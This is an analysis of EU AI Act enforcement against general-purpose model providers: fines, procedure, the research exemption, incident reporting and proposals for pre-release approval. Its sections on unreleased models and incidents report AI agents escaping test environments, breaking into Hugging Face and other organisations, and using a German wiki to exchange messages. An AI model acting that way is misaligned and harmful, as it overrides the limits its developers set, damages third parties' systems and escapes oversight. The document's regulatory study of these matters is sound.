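A single fine might not persuade a large provider to withdraw a profitable model. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion earns €3 billion a year from its model in the EU. The maximum fine would equal about ten weeks of that revenue. If the company considered only money, it might prefer to pay the fine and keep selling the model, unless it expected the Commission to fine it again.

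EU laws often solve this problem with periodic penalty payments, which accumulate for as long as a company refuses to comply. Both Article 101 and the Implementing Regulation mention such payments, but neither sets out when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. In April 2026, Uuk asked the Commission to add these rules, noting that the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, both contain full provisions, but the adopted regulation still lacks them. The Commission could argue that continued refusal after a fine is a new infringement and fine the company again, but each decision would require its own procedure.

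Few large companies would openly defy a decision ordering them to withdraw a model. They need the Commission's goodwill in other matters, and their business customers would be reluctant to use a model that the EU had declared unsafe. The gap matters more for a provider with no staff or assets in the EU, because the Commission might struggle to collect even one fine.

### From preliminary findings to the courts

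To fine a provider, the Commission first opens proceedings. When it has enough evidence, it sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider can then ask to see the file.

The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and can ask for more time before the deadline passes. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. BSA objected that companies get neither an oral hearing nor an independent hearing officer to settle disputes about procedure, although both are standard in competition cases. The adopted rules provide neither. An oral hearing could help in a dispute about how to interpret a model's test results, because officials may have follow-up questions that the written reply does not answer.

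If the Commission decides not to fine the provider, it closes the case by decision. When the case began with a complaint from a business that builds on the model, that business can comment before the case is closed. The Commission can later reopen the case, for example if the systemic risk from the model has changed significantly.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement is continuing, from the day it ends. Almost anything the Commission does to investigate restarts the five years, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue. The overall limit is ten years, not counting time spent in court.

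For example, if a provider gives a misleading answer on 1 September 2026, the Commission initially has until 1 September 2031 to fine it. If the Commission sends another request about the same conduct on 1 September 2029, the deadline moves to 1 September 2034, and it could move once more, but not beyond 1 September 2036. CCIA Europe wanted each step to pause the time limit instead of restarting it, but the Commission kept the restarts. A company could face a fine over a model it retired years earlier.

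A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The risk of an increase gives providers some reason to hesitate before appealing over the amount. If a provider challenges an order to withdraw a model, the courts ordinarily decide whether the order was lawful and do not choose a better measure. An appeal does not automatically suspend a measure, so a provider that wanted to keep selling its model in the meantime would have to ask the court for urgent relief.

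### An invented case

Suppose the provider in the earlier example releases its model on 1 July. Over the summer, several members of the Scientific Panel begin to suspect that the model helps inexperienced criminals break into hospital networks.

| Date | Step | What sets the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | At least 31 of the panel's 60 members vote for a qualified alert | The panel |
| 15 September | The AI Office decides to act on the alert | A two-week limit |
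| 1 October | The provider gives evaluators access to the model | The Commission's decision requesting access |
| 28 October | The evaluators finish testing | The Code of Practice's guideline of 20 business days, used here as an estimate |
| 12 November | The Commission concludes that it has serious and substantiated concern, and the AI Office opens a structured dialogue | No fixed limit |
| 3 December | The dialogue fails, and the Commission tells the provider which measures it plans to request | No fixed limit |
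| 17 December | The provider's time to respond ends, and the Commission can request the measures | At least ten working days |

In this case, the Commission asks the provider to limit the model to verified security companies and to block requests aimed at hospitals. It can request the restriction about 15 weeks after the alert, which would be quick for EU enforcement. By then, people would have been using the model freely for five and a half months.

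The case could also end in November, if the provider offered those same safeguards during the dialogue and the Commission made them binding. The model would then stay on the market throughout. If the provider instead refused the request in December, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million, assuming a turnover of €20 billion. Before imposing the fine, the Commission would have to open proceedings, send preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply.

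Interim measures might shorten the process to a couple of weeks. When the alert arrived, officials could check the Model Report, and if it showed that the provider had never tested the model for cyberattacks, they would have evidence of an infringement. If Article 5(3) is valid, they could then order the model off the market by mid-September. The alert alone would not be enough, because it would show that the model might be dangerous but not that the provider had broken a rule.

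### The September 2026 warning

The Commission mentioned its power to recall models at a press briefing on 11 September 2026, after a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. According to KIberblick, which relays AFP's report, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand mitigations and, "in extreme cases and where necessary", restrict, withdraw or recall them. KIberblick notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in response to specific incidents.

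Heute's *EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten Strafen* (2026), an Austrian news report, presented this as a warning that OpenAI and others would face bans unless they got their models under control. Regnier was less definite. He described what the Commission could do but did not name any model it was considering removing, and the Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU.

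The phrase "in extreme cases" does not appear in Article 93, so Regnier described the power more narrowly than the law does. His wording may reassure companies about how the Commission intends to use the power, but a remark at a press briefing would not stop the Commission from acting in a less extreme case. Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", which was true only in the sense that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models had taken effect. The rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and the Commission had done no more than ask companies for information.

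By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any measure under Article 93, interim measure, binding commitment or fine for a provider of a general-purpose model. In mid-October, Euronews described the inquiry into the summer's incidents as the first test of the rules.

The Commission would have trouble keeping the withdrawal of a widely used model secret, because customers would lose access. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that no leading model has left the EU market on the Commission's orders. Smaller changes are harder to rule out, because a provider might have added a safeguard or held back a feature after an informal talk with the AI Office, and neither would have had to disclose it.

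## Whether the powers reach models that have not been released

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI had never released the model that it said mainly caused its incident. The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn once it is on the market, but lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has any power over a model that nobody outside the company can use.

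If the powers start only at release, the AI Office cannot insist on examining a new model until customers already have it. The argument that the regime amounts to an approval requirement in practice would then be much weaker. The Office could gather evidence and raise objections in the weeks before a launch if its powers start during training.

### The research exemption

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models from the Act until the provider places the model on the market. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Article 2(1), which lists who the Act covers, includes providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market but does not mention companies that only develop them.

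Product laws commonly apply only once a manufacturer offers a product for sale, so it can build as many prototypes as it likes before then. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" in an interview with Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). He thinks experts have yet to agree on what the AI Office can do about a model before its release.

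The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test environment and affects real systems. The limit is hard to apply here because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to collect data and check that the system complies. An accidental escape does not fit that definition. Even if it did, only the exemption would cease to apply, and the duties in Chapter V would still depend on the provider placing the model on the market.

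### Duties that start before release

The best argument for a wider reading is the notification duty, which can arise before training begins. If the Act covered only released models, no provider would have to give notice that early, and the EU's Court of Justice tries to avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect.

Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development", and the Act's preamble calls for evaluations before a model first reaches the market. It would be odd to require this work before release but give nobody the power to check it until afterwards.

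The Commission relies on the idea of a model's lifecycle. It told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This position follows the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

A company could reply that the Act requires the early work only as a condition of a lawful release. It would have to test its model before launch so that it complied on launch day, but it would have no obligations if it never launched the model. The preamble partly supports this reading, since it describes early notice as a way for the AI Office to anticipate releases. If the reading is right, the Commission could fine a provider for failing to give notice, or for poor testing once the model was released, but could not make it change how it ran a model still in training.

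This reply fits the Act's wording fairly well but its purpose less well, because a company can lose control of a model that is not on sale. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the risk "materializes with technological availability", not when a model becomes available to the public. He also said lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption turned out to be very broad.

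Supporters of a wider reading can also point out that Article 2(8) exempts activities, not models or companies. Testing a model's hacking skills before release is clearly exempt, but using the same unreleased model to run part of the business is harder to describe as research.

### Three cases

How much the disagreement matters depends on what the company is doing with the model.

| Model | If the duties start at release | If they start during training |
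|---|---|---|
| Still in training | The provider owes only the notice | The provider must also assess and mitigate risks, protect the model and report serious incidents |
| Finished, but used only inside the company | No duties, unless the internal use counts as placing the model on the market | The same duties as in training, at least if the provider plans a release in the EU |
| A test version of a model already on sale | All the duties apply | All the duties apply |

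**A model in training.** The provider in the earlier example reaches the compute threshold on 10 April and releases its model on 1 July. Suppose an agent built on an early version escapes on 20 April and hacks a company in Spain. The provider should have notified the Commission of the model by 15 March, and the Commission can fine it if it did not.

On the Commission's reading, the provider has had to comply with Article 55 since 10 April. Officials could immediately ask how the provider had contained the model, and fine it if its precautions were inadequate. On the narrower reading, they would have to wait until July to ask whether the provider's risk assessment had taken the break-in into account. By then, more than ten weeks would have passed and the model would be on sale.

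A provider that has signed the Code of Practice would find the narrower reading awkward to defend, because it has already promised to write its safety framework during training. But the Code is voluntary, and signing it cannot give the Commission powers that are not in the Act.

Recital 97 in the Act's preamble says that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings would probably qualify for this exception, but one that screens job applicants would not, because it would affect their rights.

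The exception is hard to apply when an unreleased model supports a developer's main business. A company might use such a model to write and check much of the code behind its public chatbot. If the chatbot could not run without that work, the company has a weak claim to the exception. If human engineers could do the same work more slowly, it is unclear whether "essential" means that the company needs the model or only that it finds the model useful.

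Even if a model falls outside the exception, the Commission would still have to show that the company had placed it on the EU market, because a recital can help to interpret a law but cannot create a duty. That is harder if only staff in California use the model. Elisabetta Righini of Sidley Austin told The Next Web that a US address "does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach". This is true of a company that sells models in the EU, but it does not show that a model used only in an American office is on the EU market.

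The Commission told MLex in September that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. This is its boldest public claim about unreleased models, and the part about testing is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which explicitly exempts testing. Placing a model on the market also means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and losing control of a model does not ordinarily amount to supplying it to anyone.

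The claim is also hard to reconcile with what the Commission told Soares two weeks later. If the duties applied to every large model from the start of training, it would not matter whether internal use counted as placing the model on the market. The Commission may mean that the duties start early for a model the provider intends to sell in the EU, while a model the provider never intends to sell comes under the Act only if its internal use is important enough. That rule would be sensible, but Lagodinsky told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty".

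The Commission has its strongest legal case for reaching an unreleased model when it is a test version of a model already on sale. The Commission's guidelines treat all versions from one large training run as the same model, so the provider has placed that model on the market once customers in the EU can use any version. Article 2(8) then no longer exempts tests of a newer or less restricted version.

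If a company trained each generation of a model from scratch, the newest generation would be a new model even if it were sold under the same name, and the dispute about unreleased models would apply to it in full. A company could also argue that it had retrained a test version so heavily that it was no longer the same model, but it would then have to explain why it didn't need to notify the Commission again.

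### Using the models already on sale

The Commission may be able to learn a good deal about unreleased models through its powers over released ones. Any company with a systemic-risk model on the EU market must protect that model and the infrastructure it runs on. If the company tests new models on the same computers, an AI agent that escapes its test environment could reach the released model. The Commission could therefore justify asking about test environments when checking how the company protects the released model.

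The AI Office's powers seem to have reached unreleased models, at least indirectly. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests for information covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, ‘AI must remain under human direction’). A company could hardly answer that question without describing how it contains the models it is still testing.

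This approach does not work for a developer with nothing on sale in the EU. Where it does work, it gives the Commission information but not necessarily the power to act on it. Article 93 covers restricting a model's availability on the market, which could at most stop a release. The article does not mention stopping a training run or banning internal use.

The Commission might achieve more by requesting mitigation measures. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, suggested to Soares that these could include limits on internet access until a company had fixed its safety problems. Such limits would address the risk of escape more directly than taking a product off the market. Pandit also warned that a provider could respond to a market restriction by saying it had shut one model down and moved to another. But the Commission could request mitigation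 only after an evaluation raised serious concern about systemic risk, and a provider could dispute the Commission's right to evaluate an unreleased model.

Other EU laws may apply when the Act does not. Gori pointed to the Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. A manufacturer can argue in its defence that the product left its control against its will. With AI, it is unclear whether making that argument is enough or whether somebody should examine what the company did to keep control of the product. The directive does not give the AI Office power to inspect a model.

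### The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to a news item carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, and that the Commission might follow up "more formally".

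The OpenAI incident does not fit neatly into any one of the three cases. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had to secure it and report serious incidents. But OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

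Küsters, who works on digital policy at the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act's reporting duty probably did not cover the break-in, because Article 2(8) exempts tests before release and the duty applies only to models on the market. This argument is persuasive for the unreleased model, but Küsters overlooks GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The involvement of a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, supports the first part of that conclusion. A serious incident can result from a model indirectly, so OpenAI could not easily avoid the duty to report by showing that GPT-5.6 Sol had played the smaller part. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have depended on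 how the Commission interprets a model's lifecycle.

Risto Uuk rejects the idea that the research exemption could leave such a case outside the law. He told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. This is a good argument about what the law should achieve. Küsters reads the text differently but also sees the gap as a problem. He notes that aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations, and wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents before release.

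### When a provider must report an incident

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. It says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file.

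The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Breaking into a company's computers does not obviously belong on this list unless it causes one of the listed harms. The Code of Practice is clearer. According to The Next Web, it gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The time starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

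Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. If OpenAI first realised its agents were responsible that day, its report was due by 21 July, the day OpenAI went public about the breach. The duty to report already existed in July, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

These deadlines depend on the company noticing what its models have done and recognising it as serious. OpenAI's other incidents show that this can be difficult.

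| Incident | What the company told the EU |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI notified the AI Office under the Act |
| Anthropic models entered three outside organisations | Anthropic informed the Commission before going public |
| OpenAI agents used a German wiki to exchange messages | Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report |
| OpenAI agents targeted the software registry RubyGems | OpenAI had not filed a formal report by mid-September |

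The notice about Hugging Face is the clearest sign that a company treated the Act as relevant to an incident during testing, but it does not prove that OpenAI accepted the Commission's reading. OpenAI might have reported the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, or because reporting took little effort and refusing would have looked bad.

Independent researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted the RubyGems registry in May, partly to exploit a newly discovered security flaw, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about exploiting flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. If OpenAI's description is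 correct, the company may not have been required to submit one.

A fine for conduct that ended before August 2026 would be hard to defend, because the Commission could not impose fines then. But if OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident, its failure to do so arguably continued after August, when the Commission could act on it.

In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language site for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. The incident therefore fits neither of the Code's two deadlines cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes. OpenAI treated the incident as misalignment, meaning the model behaved in ways its developers had not intended, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident.

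The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report on the wiki but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. OpenAI may have filed late, and Euractiv may have relied on its own earlier coverage. The filing date matters because the incident took place in the spring and the Act requires a report without undue delay.

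Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since the one incident it clearly reported appears to be the worst. The Commission can correct a narrow interpretation if it hears about the other incidents. Outside researchers, not officials, discovered both the wiki posts and the activity on RubyGems.

Even with these gaps, the EU's rules are broader than those in the United States. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover these events.

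### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In an October interview, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). She said that several Chinese companies had also received requests. It is not clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received separate letters about their incidents or whether she was naming recipients of the August requests.

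Two days later, Euronews linked the requests to the summer's incidents. A formal request implies that the Commission thinks it has some authority over the matter, but not necessarily over every model involved. The Commission could base the requests on the companies' duties for models already on sale.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more. According to Uuk, who summarises a report in Rapporteur, its questions covered:

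- how many incidents there had been
- where the EU was affected
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor

The answer to the question about the EU could help the Commission show that an incident at an American company is its concern. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and the Commission can request mitigation only for a risk at EU level. An attack on European computers would be useful evidence of such a risk, but it would not by itself count as placing an unreleased model on the market.

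The questions about changed practices are easier to defend on a narrow reading of the Act. By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when risks were no longer acceptable. What the companies learned from testing an unreleased model should also inform how they protect released ones.

The question about monitoring is more about future models. If developers find it harder to follow how a new model reasons, they may be less able to notice an escape in time to stop or report it. The Commission may want to understand this before the companies release their next models, but asking the question does not oblige them to delay.

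### What the Commission has claimed and what remains undecided

The Commission has said publicly that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks cover a model's entire lifecycle, that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it will assess each incident separately. According to Soares, a spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission has not publicly explained how these positions fit with Article 2(8), or said that it could order a company to stop testing a model it has never released.

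Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a model be restricted from the European market, though it ultimately relies on fines to enforce a restriction. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office could not restrict models from the market and could only impose fines. He is right about enforcement but understates the Office's powers. His complaint that the Act is not enough to regulate the latest models is more persuasive for models that never reach the market.

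No court has decided whether the Commission can demand information about an unreleased model, evaluate it, or require safeguards for it. The courts also have not decided when using a model internally counts as placing it on the market. OpenAI or Anthropic could bring these issues before the EU courts by challenging a binding decision, such as an order to give evaluators access or a fine for failing to report an incident. If the companies answer the Commission's questions instead, the Commission could keep learning about unreleased models for years without having to prove that it was entitled to ask.

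## Whether the powers are moving towards approval

Some critics of AI regulation expect that a duty to inform officials will grow into a duty to ask their permission. If officials see a model before its release and it later does harm, people will blame them for letting it through, so they have a reason to want the power to stop it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have become stricter since 2021, but that doesn't necessarily mean providers must wait for permission. A lower compute threshold, for instance, brings more models into the systemic-risk class but leaves their providers free to release them.

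### From no rules to the 2024 Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It set rules for AI systems based on their use. It required an outside assessment for some biometric systems, so the EU planned something like approval for certain products from the start.

In December 2022 the member states agreed to add rules for general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. Parliament's text of June 2023 went further and covered "foundation models", roughly the models now in Chapter V, whatever people used them for. Before release, every developer would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, for example with the help of independent experts, and register the model in an EU database, but would not have needed anyone's approval.

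In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the models. France and Germany also had start-ups building such models, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

Later that month Spain, which held the Council's presidency, drafted a compromise. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets out this compromise, which described its rules for models as "only very limited obligations". Negotiators agreed the Act less than two weeks later, and the final text differs from the compromise on at least eleven points that matter here.

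| Point | November 2023 compromise | 2024 Act | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | Stricter |
| When the notice is due | Within two weeks after the model qualifies | Also when the provider knows that it will qualify | Stricter |
| Commission evaluations | "Ex-post" | The word "ex-post" is gone | Stricter |
| Access for evaluators | APIs and other remote access | Source code too | Stricter |
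| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Only after an evaluation raises serious concern | No such condition | Stricter |
| Risks to assess | Those from release and use | Those from development too | Stricter |
| Following an approved code | The provider is presumed to comply | The provider can use it to help show compliance | Stricter |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Systemic-risk models only | Looser |
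| 10,000 business users in the EU | Enough to trigger a notice | One criterion for designation | Looser |
| Open-source models | Exemption still under discussion | Exempt from some duties, unless in the systemic-risk class | Looser |
| Marking AI-generated content | Duty on the model's provider | Duty on the AI system's provider | Looser |

Seven changes made the rules for models stricter and four made them looser. Two of the stricter ones directly concern releases. Lawmakers dropped "ex-post", which left room to argue that the Commission can evaluate a model before it reaches the market. They also let the Commission ask for a model's withdrawal without evaluating it first. But none of the eleven changes requires a provider to get permission.

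The count also depends on which earlier text the Act is compared with. The compromise was a bargaining position, written just after three large governments had asked for less regulation, so almost any final deal with Parliament would look strict beside it. Compared with Parliament's text of June 2023, the Act looks looser in important respects, because it dropped the duty to reduce risks for most developers and the duty to register models in a public database for all of them. But it also gave the Commission central powers over models, which Parliament's text had not spelled out in the same way.

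### Changes between drafts of the Code

Experts published drafts of the Code of Practice in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. Four changes to the safety rules stand out, two towards approval and two away from it.

The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. By the third draft, companies had to assess only the four risks that remain compulsory today, and discrimination had moved to a list of risks for them to consider. Benifei and other negotiators of the Act complained to Virkkunen that month. The final Code partly met their objection by requiring companies to search for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights.

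The requirement for external testing became firmer over successive drafts. The first draft left companies a lot of room to decide when independent experts should assess a model. The third required this before release by default, except for models that were safe enough, and the final version kept the rule with exceptions. The Code became less demanding about publication. Early drafts expected companies to publish their safety frameworks and reports with sensitive parts removed, but the final Code asks only for summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

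Every draft of the code left the decision to release a model with the company. The drafters argued about how much evidence a company should gather and who should see it. They could hardly have required official approval, since a voluntary code cannot create a licensing authority.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Parliament and the Council had their first chance to add an approval rule in 2026, when they amended the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, makes 43 numbered amendments to the Act, only one of which changes Chapter V. The regulation does not change the duties in Articles 51 to 55, the enforcement powers in Articles 88 to 94 or the fines in Article 101. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from the June vote, described the amendments as simplification that kept the law's main provisions.

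The one change to Chapter V slightly reduces the Commission's power. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could use an implementing act to approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. Now it can only assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. Lawmakers reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need formal approval.

The best-known change, the delay to the high-risk rules, also reduced regulation for the time being, since those rules contain the Act's outside assessments.

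The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office has powers over these systems that the Commission lacks over models.

| Power | Over these AI systems | Over general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a company's premises in the EU | Yes | No |
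| Charge daily penalties until a company complies | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Mentioned, but with no rules |
| Fine a company for breaking a binding commitment | Yes | No separate ground for a fine |
| Assess a product before release | Some high-risk systems | No |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the daily penalty could reach about €2.7 million. Lawmakers also clarified that a company does not have to answer a "simple request" for information about one of these systems. They did not clarify this for requests about models under Article 91, although the Commission was about to send its first such requests.

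Some of the new powers could affect models indirectly. The AI Office may use what it finds in an inspection "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which includes Chapter V's rules on general-purpose models. An inspector checking whether a chatbot breaks the Act's new ban on fake intimate images might find evidence that the company had tested its model badly. The company would presumably object that using this evidence would evade the limits on the AI Office's powers over models. No court has considered the point.

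Critics who expect the AI Office's access to models to lead to a requirement for its permission could point to the last row of the table. If a company builds a facial-recognition system on its own model and the system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is now responsible for that assessment. The office that supervises the model would therefore also be in charge of clearing a product built on it.

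This is still poor evidence of a move towards approval for models. The assessment requirement for biometric systems dates from the 2021 proposal, and the Omnibus changed who is responsible for it. The Commission must also entrust the assessments to notified bodies.

Christoph warned before the vote that the new tasks would worsen the AI Office's staff shortage. The Omnibus includes a promise of "adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget procedure and doesn't specify a number of posts. Since the office has more products to supervise and no guaranteed number of staff, it is not obvious that it is preparing to approve every large model.

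### What a move to approval would take

The Commission can change much of the regime without new legislation, but it cannot add a duty to wait for approval.

| What would change | Who decides | Could it make providers wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on what the Act means | The Commission | No, and they do not bind the courts |
| The Code of Practice | Drafters and companies, with an assessment by the Commission | Only companies that agreed to it |
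| The compute threshold, designation criteria and contents of the documentation | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No |
| Procedures for evaluations and fines | The Commission, after a committee of member states votes | No |
| Duties before release | Parliament and the Council | Yes |

The Commission does not fully control even the changes in the third row. Parliament and the Council each have three months to block a delegated act, and either can extend that to six. If the Commission adopted a new threshold and notified them on 1 February 2027, the threshold would normally take effect in May at the earliest. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

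Changing the Code is probably the easiest way to get something close to a waiting period. A new version could, for example, set the deadline for filing the Model Report at 30 days before release, which would give officials time to raise objections. But companies could refuse to sign it, and a signatory that received no response within 30 days could still release its model.

A real approval rule would need an amendment to the Act. Only the Commission can formally propose one, though Parliament can ask it to. Parliament would then have to agree, along with at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy have close to half between them, so if they returned to their 2023 position, they would need only one ally to block the amendment.

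The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the original Act took more than three years. The Omnibus was quick partly because a deadline was approaching and it mostly eased burdens on companies. A licensing system for AI would be more contentious, and lawmakers would have to decide what counts as safe enough and how long officials could take to answer an application.

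Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028, including whether it has sufficient powers, and to report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029. The Omnibus did not change these dates. The Commission can propose changes earlier, as it did with the Omnibus, only fifteen months after the Act entered into force. An approval rule proposed in August 2028 might enter into force in April 2029 if it moved as fast as the Omnibus, or in late 2031 if it took as long as the original Act.

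### Proposals for testing before release

The proposal with the most political weight is a joint statement that leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed with the Commission in September 2026. The statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), warns of serious risks if developers and governments do not manage advanced models properly. As Stanciuc reports, it calls for mandatory testing before launch and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. The signatories also want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

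Von der Leyen signed the statement, and so did the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whose country had preferred self-regulation three years earlier. But mandatory testing is not approval, and Article 55 already requires testing for the most capable models. The summary does not say who would decide whether a model had passed, or whether a company could launch one that had failed. The US, China and the UK had not signed the statement when the Dutch government published it.

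A week earlier, von der Leyen had called for pacing the development of the most advanced models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada and the UK (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). The News International reported that she also called for international collaboration on testing. But her planned talks with the companies suggest that she wanted their agreement more than a power to overrule them.

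The Commission had already adopted an action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirements in action plan on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* classes it as including testing requirements. The Commission can use an action plan to announce a future law or fund testing, but the plan cannot by itself require a company to hold back a model.

Most of the year's other proposals, including Hungary's safety teams and the November open letter, would not give officials a veto. Benifei discussed with Jahangir a new approach to liability that would fill the gap left when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but this would not give officials a veto either. WeMove Europe demands something like a permission requirement in its petition, but campaigners cannot propose EU laws.

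The EU is also seeking a global agreement. It renewed its push for one through the G7, the G20 and the UN after the US midterm elections weakened President Trump, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Such an agreement might eventually require models to be approved, and it would address the worry that strict rules in Europe alone would only drive companies away. In public, Virkkunen has so far argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack are international, which supports common rules of some kind but not specifically approval.

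### Pressure in the other direction

In September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could deal with cybersecurity risks and prevent a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). This is a milder version of what France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023. If companies write the standards, officials have less reason to judge each model themselves. Industry is not united on this, and only months earlier Anthropic had asked the US Congress to let the government block dangerous models.

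In 2025, European executives asked for a pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules but kept the timetable for general-purpose models, even though the US government objected to binding AI rules in general. France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold, but the threshold has not changed. Lobbying has probably done more to prevent the rules for models from expanding than to reduce them.

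### How much the record can show

Between 2021 and 2024, EU lawmakers went from having no rules for general-purpose models to giving the Commission extensive powers over them. Changes since then have been mixed, and the largest addition, the power to order interim measures, came from the Commission's own procedural rules. Lawmakers never made a model's release depend on an official's approval.

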